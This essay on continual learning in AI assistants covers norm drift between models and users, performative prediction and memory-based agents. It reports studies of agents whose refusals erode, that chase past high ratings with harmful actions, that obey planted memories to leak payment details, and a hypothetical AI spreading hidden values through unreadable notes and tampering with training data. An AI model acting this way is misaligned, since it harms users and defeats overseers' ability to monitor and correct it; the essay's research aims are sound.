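The following model illustrates what could happen if the influence runs both ways. Its numbers are invented. It covers one norm, how readily an assistant questions a user's plan. At 0, the assistant speaks up whenever it finds a serious flaw, and at 1 it does so only if asked. The assistant's norm is x, and its users' norm is u. At each step, which could be a day, training moves the assistant a fraction a of the way towards its users, and using the assistant moves them a fraction b of the way towards it:

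xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + a(uₜ − xₜ)

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + b(xₜ − uₜ)

Let the assistant start at 0 and the users at 1, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.01. After one step, the assistant is at 0.05 and the users are at 0.99. The gap shrinks by 6% at every step, and both sides settle at

a / (a + b) = 0.05 / 0.06 ≈ 0.83.

The assistant moves five times as fast as the users, so it covers five sixths of the distance between them. The side that adapts more slowly has more influence on the result.

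Freezing the assistant sets a to 0, but the users' norms still move. They fall to about 0.37 (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100 steps and keep falling toward 0. Freezing a model therefore doesn't protect its users' norms, because the users then do all the adapting.

Ordinary releases fall in between. Suppose the company releases a new version every 20 steps, and each one closes 64% of the remaining gap, as 20 small updates would if the users' norms didn't change. Both sides then settle at 0.74. The users move about a quarter of the original distance instead of a sixth, because they adapt to each release while it is frozen.

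### Adding noise and an anchor

Real influences are irregular, so suppose each side also gets a small random push at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The continuously updated assistant and its users still stay close, with a typical gap of about 0.04, but their shared position now wanders because nothing pulls it back. The standard deviation of this norm drift is about 0.09 after 100 steps, 0.27 after 1,000 and 0.85 after 10,000. A developer who checked only whether the assistant agreed with its users would not detect the drift, however far the two had moved.

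Anchoring the assistant to its original checkpoint limits the random variation. If each update also pulls the assistant 2% of the way back towards that checkpoint, at 0, the variation levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.09 for the assistant and 0.13 for the users. The anchor also changes the values they move towards. The table shows the results without noise.

| How the assistant changes | Assistant after 100 steps | Users after 100 steps | Where both end up |
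|---|---|---|---|
| Update at every step | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| New release every 20 steps | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Update at every step, with an anchor | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |

An anchored assistant's norms first move toward its users' norms, then slowly return to the anchor, and the users' norms follow. The two are stable together only at the anchor, and they take longer to reach it when the anchor is weaker.

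The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a related safeguard called a drift bound, which limits a model's total distance from the tested version. If the bound in this example were 0.3, the assistant's norms would stop moving at 0.3, and its users' norms would eventually reach 0.3 too.

These results exaggerate the assistant's power, because they assume its users have no other source of norms. Suppose outside influences pull users back towards 1 as strongly as the assistant pulls them towards itself. With a frozen assistant, users settle halfway, at 0.5. With the anchored one, they settle at 0.78 and the assistant at 0.56. With continuous updating and no anchor, both end up at 1. Outside influences limit how far a fixed model moves its users, and determine where an unanchored model ends up.

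### When repeated retraining settles

Researchers had already studied this kind of feedback in simpler prediction systems. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it thinks is likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

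In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D. Here the distribution depends on the deployed model, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ), where θ is the model's weights. A developer who retrains on the latest data chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ),

where ℓ is the loss, or error. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.

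One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In one version, the chance of heads is 0.5 + μ + εθ and the model predicts 0.5 + θ, where μ is the coin's natural bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, retraining from θ = 0 gives θ = 0.2, then 0.22, then 0.222, and settles at μ/(1 − ε), about 0.222. At that point the prediction equals the actual chance of heads, which the prediction has helped to raise.

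Retraining settles here because each change in the model causes a smaller change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. Retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

In the general result, ε limits how far the data can shift when the weights change by a given amount. β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. γ is the least curvature the loss can have, so a larger γ means the loss rises more steeply as the weights move away from their best setting. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was.

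If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In an extreme example from the paper, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts 0.5 or more and always 1 if it predicts less, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A chatbot could cycle similarly if users complained about too many refusals after every strict update and too few after every lenient one. Training can also converge with frequent small updates instead of occasional retraining, although the paper's proof of this requires the data to respond less strongly to the model.

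The stable model is not necessarily the one with the lowest error. In the coin example, the lowest error comes at μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25, where the bolder prediction makes the coin a little more biased and therefore easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which the stable model and the best one must be close, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that they can be far apart in general. It proposes minimising the error directly, taking the model's influence into account. That makes sense for a bank, but it could reward an assistant for making people more predictable.

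Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, found that retraining settles on a stable model in more cases, and does so faster in experiments, if it also uses data collected under earlier versions. The old data therefore act somewhat like an anchor, keeping the model near its earlier versions. Reusing them also resembles the replay that protects a model against forgetting.

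The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't guarantee that a language model will settle, because it requires a loss with a single lowest point, which large neural networks don't generally have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights. The original theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, but an earlier version of an assistant may have shaped what users expect from the current one.

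### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that feedback between language models and their users will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift. In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people all estimate an unknown number. Each person combines their own noisy measurements with the AI system's estimate, which in turn combines everyone's reports.

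The trouble is double counting. A person's own evidence comes back to her through the AI system, and she treats it as independent confirmation. She becomes more confident and reports that confidence, which the system then passes on to everyone. If λ₁ is how much the system trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the system, the group becomes certain of a false answer whenever

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

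With 100 people, the condition is met when both levels of trust are slightly above 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. In numerical simulations, the group found the right answer when the left side of the condition was 0.9, and became certain of a wrong answer in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

A larger user base does not necessarily make this worse, because people may give each opinion less weight as the group grows. The mathematical version also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI system learns independently of people, such as from a proof. Both would move the group's beliefs back towards the truth.

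The researchers then simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, which began with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority" presented as an expert, which was actually another copy of the same model summarising their opinions. Across four topics, the group's opinions converged, usually near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can occur when opinions are expressed in words as well as numbers, but it is weak evidence about people because all the participants were the same model, and the group may have ended up where that model already leaned.

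### What happened when ChatGPT's models changed

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They used about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year, and removed nearly 98,000 that looked like automated use. Software extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree of related ideas. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. It used a diversity score that was 1 if all the concepts in a set of messages were unrelated and 0 if they were identical.

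Over the year, diversity on these subjects fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed abruptly when the site switched to a new version of either model. By the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test, but at one of them most of the other measures showed no clear change.

They then followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for time, language and other factors. All six measures of diversity suggested a fall after new versions arrived, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

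Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version can differ from the old one in its abilities, its style and what it refuses, and any of these could change what people type without a feedback loop. People may also ask a chatbot about fewer subjects while their beliefs stay as varied as before. If a feedback loop did cause the drops, freezing a model between releases would slow the loop without stopping it, because each of these models was frozen while it was in service.

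### Conventions among language models

Language models can also develop shared norms among themselves. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see the results of their last five interactions but were not told that they belonged to a group.

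Every group settled on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama-3.1-70B agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, consistent with chance. By the third, they chose it about 56% of the time. The agents had begun to respond differently to mirror-image histories. After one pattern of two failed matches, they chose M 85% of the time, but when the letters in that pattern were swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. A developer who tested one agent without any history would have missed this bias.

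The researchers then added agents that always used the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama-3.1-70B groups sometimes abandoned the weaker letter even without these agents. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a similar experiment with ten groups of people, in which bots made up between 15% and 35% of each group. Ashery and colleagues put the tipping point in such experiments at about 25%.

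Critics argued that the results might reflect naming games in the models' training data, and that it is trivial for an agent to repeat a letter that has just worked. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answered that this objection overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points. That fairly answers the charge of triviality, but letters are still a poor substitute for norms, because a preference for M that nobody trained into a model should be easier to change than a trained refusal of dangerous requests.

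The agents' weights stayed the same, and the convention existed only in their records of recent games. So a company can freeze a model's weights and still see new norms form among agents that remember each other's behaviour. Norms can also differ between groups of agents. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents that chose their own contacts formed political echo chambers. When the researchers imposed a random or fixed network, one camp came to dominate.

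None of these experiments tests the whole loop. Qiu and colleagues observed real people but not how their messages affected later training, and Ashery and colleagues left mixed groups of people and models to future research. Chen and colleagues list drifting preferences among the problems for methods that keep a model aligned as it learns. A direct test would randomly assign people to a frozen or continuously updated assistant, then measure the norms of both the people and the assistants for months. Qiu and colleagues think companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run randomised trials of this kind.

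### Corruption or moral change

Drift can improve a model's norms. If an assistant had been anchored in 1972 to the views of the American public, including those of the large minority that wanted to ban interracial marriage, every safeguard that kept it close to its starting point would also have preserved its mistakes. User feedback would have been one way to correct them.

This case looks the same in the illustrative model as one in which flattery or propaganda has moved the users. When other influences in their lives pulled the users towards 1, a frozen assistant at 0 held them at 0.5. The assistant blocked half of a moral improvement if 1 is a better norm, or prevented half of the damage if 1 is a worse one. The arithmetic is the same either way, so a developer needs some other reason to accept or resist a change.

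Comparing an assistant's users with people who don't use it can help show whether the assistant is following a change in society or causing one among its users. If non-users' views have changed in the same way, the assistant is probably following society. If only users' views have changed, the assistant may have influenced them, and their approval of its new norms would then partly reflect that influence. The test can mislead because users may be the first to learn something true, and they can pass the assistant's norms on to friends who have never used it. The comparison also gets harder as fewer people avoid AI.

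Another clue is how the change happened. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the unusual amount of lasting change in views on gay rights to the issue's prominence. Americans debated it openly, so people on both sides knew what was changing and could object. An assistant that becomes slightly less willing to question its users after each of a thousand updates may never cause such a debate, so nobody would have to defend the change, though it might still be an improvement.

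There is also a case for replacing models altogether. In *How the Problem Stands at the Moment*, part of an essay on generations, the sociologist Karl Mannheim imagined a society in which one generation lived for ever and no other followed. He thought its basic attitudes would probably become permanent and one-sided unless its members had unusually flexible minds. A society loses some of what it has learnt when new generations replace old ones, but the newcomers can also drop what is no longer useful because they meet the culture afresh.

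A continuously updated model is a little like that immortal generation. It may be flexible enough to avoid getting stuck, but the results on forgetting suggest it could lose valuable norms along with outdated ones. A new release gives the developer a chance to decide which norms to keep, although a release built from its predecessor's weights and conversations may carry over its mistakes too.

Developers could also combine the two approaches by letting a model learn continuously and revising its anchor from time to time. In the illustration, moving the anchor from 0 to 1 eventually brings both the assistant and its users to 1. Changing the norm would require an explicit decision, which people could dispute before the anchor moved. The strength of the anchor could also vary by topic, so that an assistant adapts quickly to what users consider polite but hardly changes how it responds to requests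 for help with weapons.

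## Agents that change through memory instead of weights

An agent that learns by taking notes can behave differently whenever its notes change, even though its weights stay at the tested checkpoint. Pulling a model's weights back towards that checkpoint therefore does nothing to restrain this kind of agent.

### The memory cycle

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent refunds a late return because the courier lost the parcel for a week, and the customer gives it five stars. The agent writes a note about the case and later condenses it and a few others into the line "refunds lead to high ratings". When another customer complains about a scratched lid, the agent searches its notes for anything about complaints and loads that line into its context. It then offers a refund she hasn't asked for. If she gives five stars too, the agent has more evidence for the same conclusion.

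*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) writes the update as

Mₜ₊₁ = T(Mₜ, eₜ; π).

Mₜ is the memory before a task, eₜ is what happened during the task, and π is the policy for what to write, merge, look up and delete. T combines them into the new memory, Mₜ₊₁. The agent's next decision still comes from P_θ(d | c) with the same weights θ, but the context c now includes part of Mₜ₊₁. Some agents also revise π, so they learn how to manage their memory as well as what to put in it.

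A note affects behaviour only if the agent finds and uses it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls it functional forgetting when an old note is still in the store but ranks too low in searches to reach the context. A rule such as "ask before refunding more than £50" could stop working this way, even though an auditor would still find it in the store.

ChatGPT runs much of this cycle in the background. OpenAI (2026) lists three aims for its memory: to carry useful context into later chats, to follow preferences such as a vegetarian diet, and to stay current, since a note about a party planned for next Saturday is out of date once that day has passed. The 2024 system kept a list of saved memories, which often went stale or contradicted each other unless users tidied the list. The version that began rolling out in June 2026 updates memories automatically and gives users a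 summary they can review and manage, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026).

Like Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent OpenClaw keep memories of their users, according to *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026).

### What repeated summarising leaves out

Agents summarise their notes because a long store takes a lot of computation to search and distracts the model. When the shop's agent condensed its note about the refund, it left out an important detail, the reason the refund was given.

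*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic drift" for the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarising. Each summary becomes the source for the next, so a detail that drops out once cannot come back. If, for illustration, each round had a 95% chance of keeping a qualification, the qualification would have about a 36% chance of surviving 20 rounds (0.95²⁰). Each summary may look like a fair account of the one before it, so someone who compares only consecutive versions will see little wrong.

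Losing one sentence from its context can change what an agent does. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) cites a case in which a user had told an agent not to delete her emails. Software compacted the agent's context to save space and dropped the instruction, and the agent deleted the emails.

Lam and colleagues propose checking each change for consistency before the agent stores it, and anchoring the memory to some record of the truth. An unedited log of the original events could serve as that record, at the price of storing it and sometimes rereading it. They also propose letting old notes fade. The relevance of a note would be

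w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ),

where Δτ is the time since the agent last retrieved it, η sets how quickly notes fade and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a note that nobody has needed for 60 days keeps 14% of its relevance. The proposal is conceptual, and the formula has an awkward consequence. Retrieving a note restarts its clock, so the agent would forget a sound rule for a rare emergency while a bad habit that it uses every day stayed fresh.

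### Fewer refusals after three rounds of coding

Notes can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the term misevolution for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself, without anyone attacking it. Their main memory test used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts, running on the large open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B. They had it work through a benchmark of real software problems for three rounds, then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without its strategies in the context.

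| Agent | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With strategies from three rounds of coding | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| The same, told to treat memories as references and decide independently | 66.9% | 13.1% |

In the second row, a quarter of the requests led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack, presumably because the agent tried and failed. All three rows used the same model, and the agent had gathered its strategies from ordinary programming work.

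Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience without thinking about the present case. The last row fits that explanation, since a short reminder to think independently recovered part of the loss. But they compared strategies only with no memory at all, so perhaps any long passage about solving programming problems would make the model more inclined to write the code. A control group with equally long but irrelevant notes would help separate the two explanations.

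### Learning that refunds earn high ratings

In a second set of memory tests, Shao and colleagues found what they call deployment-time reward hacking. The agent repeats an action that went along with success in the past, even where it doesn't serve the user or the business. Composer's broken tool calls, described earlier, exploited a training score in a similar way, but this agent picks up the shortcut by reading its own records, without any training.

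The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one case, a medical agent's history favoured reassurance. The next user had been shot, and the agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, offered comfort and suggested deep breathing. Leading models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the historically successful but harmful action in more than 60% of cases. None of the seven models tested did so without the memories. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, so capable models don't necessarily resist this effect. Telling the models to treat memories as references cut the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

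People wrote those histories to create a conflict, so 60% is not an estimate of how often agents go wrong in real use. In a longer simulation, the history built up by itself as an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Based on the logs, the likely cause was one event between rounds 50 and 60, when the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

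This was a single scenario with ten test requests at a time, but it illustrates a problem with monitoring such agents. Fifty steady rounds gave no warning because the change depended on one customer. Testing at fixed intervals would find a slow decline, but here a developer would also have to check what the agent wrote after unusual events.

### The same risks in retrained models and homemade tools

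Shao and colleagues separately tested systems that do change their weights. One, Absolute-Zero, sets itself coding problems and trains on solving them. Safety declined in every self-trained model they tested, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual over 200 steps, unlike the customer-service agent's sudden collapse. In one model, further safety training raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. After retraining, SEAgent, a computer-use agent and a different system from SE-Agent, no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing websites.

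Agents can also keep programs instead of notes. In tests of eight models, an agent wrote a small tool for one task and reused it in a more sensitive one, and the outcome was unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average. The researchers designed the 25 cases around known kinds of vulnerability, so the rate should be lower for ordinary tasks. In one realistic example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which someone could use to identify the patients.

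Even a change in an agent's workflow can make it less safe. Another system, with its weights frozen, searched for the most effective way to do programming tasks and settled on making three attempts and combining them, a procedure that would have looked harmless to any reader. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step favored detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malicious request is often the most dangerous.

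### Harmless preferences in the wrong place

The memories in these experiments were about the agent's work. Dabas and colleagues asked whether true, harmless facts about a user's private life could also change how an agent does an unrelated professional job. One of their simulated users likes to skim novels and later asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue. The tool has a setting for how thoroughly to check the data. The right choice is "comprehensive", but the agent may pick "quick".

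They compared three conditions. In the first the agent had no memories of this kind. In the neutral condition it had five or six mundane memories, and in the biased condition it had the same number of memories showing a trait such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk. The neutral memories matched the biased ones in length and detail, which is the control missing from the refusal experiment. For each condition, the researchers counted how many critical settings changed for the worse compared with the agent's choice without memory:

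r = (settings that got worse) / (all critical settings).

If three of four critical settings got worse, r would be 0.75. Subtracting the neutral rate from the biased rate gives the drift caused by the content of the memories, excluding the effect of simply having memories.

Across eight models, the average rate was between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories and between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased ones. The drift persisted when three popular memory systems selected what to store and retrieve. These systems often removed the personal context of a preference, so "skims novels" could become a general instruction to prefer speed, leaving the model unable to tell that the preference was about novels.

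These are worst cases, because an automated process had revised each of the 105 scenarios up to four times to maximize the drift. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings, such as "quick". This overlap explains much of the drift in GPT-5.4 but little of it in Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove the overlap, only 41% of the effect remained in GPT-5.4, compared with 85% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

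Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 real tools to see how common vulnerable ones are, and flagged 10% as having settings that personal traits might influence. They caused drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged tools. These results suggest that a determined search could cause drift in roughly one tool in seven. In one test, the agent changed a code project from private to public, exposing code subject to American health privacy law.

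Telling models to ignore irrelevant memories helped, as did filtering memories for relevance, but neither solved the problem. In Llama 3.3 70B, the biased memories moved the model's internal signals in the same direction as an explicit order to behave that way. A remark about a user's habits works partly like a command, which may be why the effect is hard to remove.

### Planted memories

Someone can also deliberately plant a misleading memory in an agent's store, for instance through a web page or document that the agent reads. The planted memory takes effect as soon as the agent retrieves it, whereas poisoned ratings do harm only after a model is trained on them. It can also sit unused for weeks until a relevant task comes up, which makes the harm hard to trace back to the page that caused it.

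When an agent acts strangely after loading several memories, it's hard to tell which one was responsible. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent that retrieves five memories before booking a flight. A routine-looking memory causes the agent to send the payment details to an attacker, while the most suspicious-looking one is harmless.

Their solution is to rerun the task from the same point with one memory neutralised at a time. If the agent behaves properly only when a particular memory is neutralised, that memory caused the problem. Doing this for every action would be far too slow once the agent is in use, since five memories require five reruns. Pan and colleagues therefore do the reruns in advance and train a smaller model to predict their results. This model scores each memory before the agent acts and flags the risky ones, and they report that it does so accurately.

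However, changing one note at a time doesn't reveal the cause when two notes contain the same bad instruction. Neutralising either note leaves the other in place, so the agent behaves as badly as before and neither note appears to be responsible.

### Could values spread through shared memory?

In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that when many copies of an agent share a memory, some values would spread through it especially well. A copy that wants lasting influence over the world has a reason to write notes that will make later copies want it too, whereas most goals give an agent no reason to influence its other copies. A value that spreads this way could become common even if it started out very rare, and Mallen thinks many such values are dangerous.

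He imagines an AI system that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does nothing important, but sometimes it leaves a note in a form people can't read, and later copies become more committed to the cause. Eventually they might secretly tamper with the training data for future models.

Whether a value spreads depends on R, the number of new copies each affected copy influences before its notes disappear. If R is 1.2, one affected copy leads to about 38 in the twentieth round of copying (1.2²⁰), but if R is 0.8, the value dies out. Mallen's proposed countermeasures would mostly lower R or help people notice the spread early. Developers could keep several separate memory stores, run some copies without memory, or delete memories periodically. They could also use a copy without access to the shared memory to monitor the others, although it might miss bad actions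 because it lacks the context.

Testing before release is unlikely to settle the matter, because a developer can fill an artificial memory with as many notes as a real one but can't easily reproduce months of keeping some notes and discarding others.

The observed cases are much more limited. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives two examples. Some chatbots have taken on "spiral personas" that spread through people, by encouraging users to post prompts that bring out the same persona in other chats. Several Claude Code agents working on one task can also share a file of instructions, which gives them a channel between agents but isn't evidence that values have spread through one. Mallen calls the risk "currently speculative" and knows of no clear example.

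A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* objects that selection among text notes is milder than reinforcement learning. The commenter argues that a few notes are very unlikely to give a model a desire for power if it came through training without one, and that bad shortcuts and low-quality work should spread first because they bring benefits sooner.

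The reply is that deployment gives an agent more reason to think ahead. Almost nothing an agent does in training matters once the exercise ends, but its work on a real project remains and later copies will continue it, so influencing those copies is an obvious way to protect the project. The commenter accepts that long-term thinking is more natural in deployment, but still doubts that any text, even one found after a hard search, could turn a current model with fixed weights into a schemer. That doubt might not extend to notes in a form other than text.

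So far, the evidence fits the commenter's prediction better. The agents that Shao and colleagues tested picked up habits that earned high ratings, but they showed no sign of wider goals. However, the agents did not share a memory, and the tests were short.

An agent could spread its conclusions to other copies without setting out to do so. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an agent may face a conflict between, say, honesty and helpfulness and work out which should come first. Without memory, the agent loses that conclusion when the session ends, but if copies share memory, one copy's answer could become the rule for all of them without anyone having approved it.

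### Text and weights compared

Developers can store what an agent learns in either form, and some combine them.

| | Text notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People can read each note | Testers have to infer most lessons from behaviour |
| Deletion | One note at a time, along with any summaries made from it | No reliable way to remove one lesson |
| Copying | Anyone with access can copy a small file | Requires a copy of the weights or adapter |
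| Rollback | Can reverse one change if the system keeps a history | Returns to an earlier checkpoint and loses all later lessons |
| New base model | Can read the old notes, but may act on them differently | Usually needs training again |

Storing memory as text has clear advantages for oversight, but they are smaller than they first appear. A reviewer would have seen nothing wrong with the note about skimming novels or the planted note about payments. Reviewers can see what the agent has kept, but not how the model will use it. Deleting a note also doesn't fully remove its content if the agent has already worked it into a summary. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* observes that existing systems often lose the links between a general rule and the events that led to it, so nobody can tell which rules to withdraw when one of those events turns out to be a mistake.

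Easy copying also creates a risk that an agent could reproduce itself. If everything it has learnt is in a few files, it could copy those files and use them to start another agent, without having to steal a model's weights.

*Memory Depth, Not Memory Access* (Han, 2026) compared retrieved notes with occasional updates to a small adapter, using invented streams of 200 events per user. On two small models, notes did better on recent facts, with 96% and 97% accuracy compared with less than 50% for the adapter. But after Han cleared the working context, the adapter followed the user's lasting goals 81% and 90% of the time, compared with 39% for notes. The same adapter settings failed on a larger model, Mistral-7B, which did worse than chance until Han made each update gentler. The right update strength evidently differs from model to model, and a developer may discover this only after choosing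 the wrong one.

### A model for each person

Giving each person a separate memory or set of weights would stop some users' feedback from changing the model for everyone. The 1,000 objectors in the earlier example would change only their own assistants.

Gwern proposes going further, with "guardian angels" that imitate one person's values and preferences closely enough to act for them. He considers today's memory features far too simple, since they mostly record facts such as where someone lives. He would instead update the weights continually by training the model to predict new text the user writes, a method called dynamic evaluation. Training would include some older data to limit forgetting, and the model would ask the user questions whenever it was unsure.

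Gwern expects this to make alignment easier. A personal model can ask its user what they want, whereas a company has to decide for millions of people who disagree. The model's values can also drift, as long as they drift slowly enough not to matter much within one lifetime. A model that belongs to one person should also be harder to trick with a stranger's instructions, which a general assistant may obey because it can't tell whom it works for.

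Asking the user works only while the user's answers are independent of the model. Gwern wants the guardian angel to screen all incoming messages for scams and propaganda. In the previous section's simple model of mutual influence, outside influences stopped an assistant from moving its users all the way to its own position. An assistant that decides which messages its user reads controls part of that outside influence. If its judgement went wrong, the user would be less likely to notice, and no other users would see the same fault and complain.

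Companies are starting to build more personal systems. The startup First Person Labs aims for models more personalised than ChatGPT with its memory or Claude Code with its notes, according to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. That aim doesn't specify a method, so it is too early to count the company among those that change weights for each user. Engram's founders want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows a company as a long-serving employee would, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Any capture would then be local to a team instead of a person.

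Local capture can still do harm. A user who wants only agreement can train an assistant to agree, and nobody else's ratings will correct it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a workshop report, warns that systems which optimise for engagement learn what gets a reliable reaction instead of what helps someone make progress. It adds that people can see little of how these systems represent them and have few ways to correct errors. OpenAI can train on saved memories, so habits that began in separate assistants could also end up in the next shared release.

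When copies of an assistant learn separately, they also drift apart. Suppose a million people start with the same assistant, and each copy's norm takes independent random steps with a standard deviation of 0.01, as in the earlier illustration. After 1,000 updates, a typical copy is about 0.32 from the tested release, and two copies typically differ by about 0.45. The average across copies may have hardly moved, so a developer who tracked only the average would miss these changes.

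Finding the most dangerous assistants means testing many of them. If one in 1,000 has become dangerous, and a million users each have their own, then 1,000 are dangerous. A random sample of 1,000 assistants would still have a 37% chance of containing none of them. The developer would need to test about 3,000 to cut that chance to 5%, and then test again as the assistants kept changing. Each test would also involve the memory or weights of an assistant that knows its owner's private life, and many owners would have good reason to refuse.

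## What fixed releases hold in place, and what could replace them

Thorough testing takes time, and an assistant that keeps learning may have changed by the time the results arrive. Freezing a model avoids this problem. It also gives the developer a last chance to correct the model before release and a version to return to, and it gives researchers, investigators and critics something stable to examine. A company that lets its models learn continuously has to get these benefits some other way or do without them.

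### Test results that expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. These findings hold until the next version if the company freezes CodeBot, but they can go out of date in several ways if CodeBot learns from its users.

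Besides gradually refusing less, a model that keeps learning may pick up attack techniques from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer those more cautiously. This last change is the most troublesome because repeating the tests would not reveal it.

How soon the results go out of date depends partly on the speed of updating. Suppose testers need two weeks to evaluate a checkpoint, and the developer replaces it every five hours, as Cursor has done with Composer. Two weeks is 336 hours, and

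336 / 5 ≈ 67,

so the developer gets through about 67 checkpoints during one evaluation. Hiring more testers would not remove the delay. With 67 teams working in parallel, the developer could get a report on every checkpoint, but each report would arrive almost two weeks after users had moved on to another one. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan adds that current evaluations cost too much to run continually.

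An old report may still be roughly right if the updates are small, but the Oxford group says no mature theory shows for how long. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes the main drawback of learning after release as "loss of certification", because benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to a specific set of weights.

Results can become outdated even when the weights don't change. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers wanted the company to justify how long the argument would hold and say what behaviour would invalidate it. They were concerned because the argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to add some of them to models. A developer can repeat the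 argument for each numbered release, but if a model gains those abilities through use, there is no obvious time to do so.

### A last chance to correct the model

In ordinary development, nothing changes the weights after the final round of safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage. The developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, add examples of good behaviour and check the result. When a model learns on the job, its training tasks come from its work, and by default nobody selects them for their effect on its character.

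The essay compares this with how jobs change people. Someone paid by the billable hour may become less honest about how they spend their time, and someone in sales may become more manipulative. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI use. The training optimized for what the student wanted, which included hiding the agent's part in the work.

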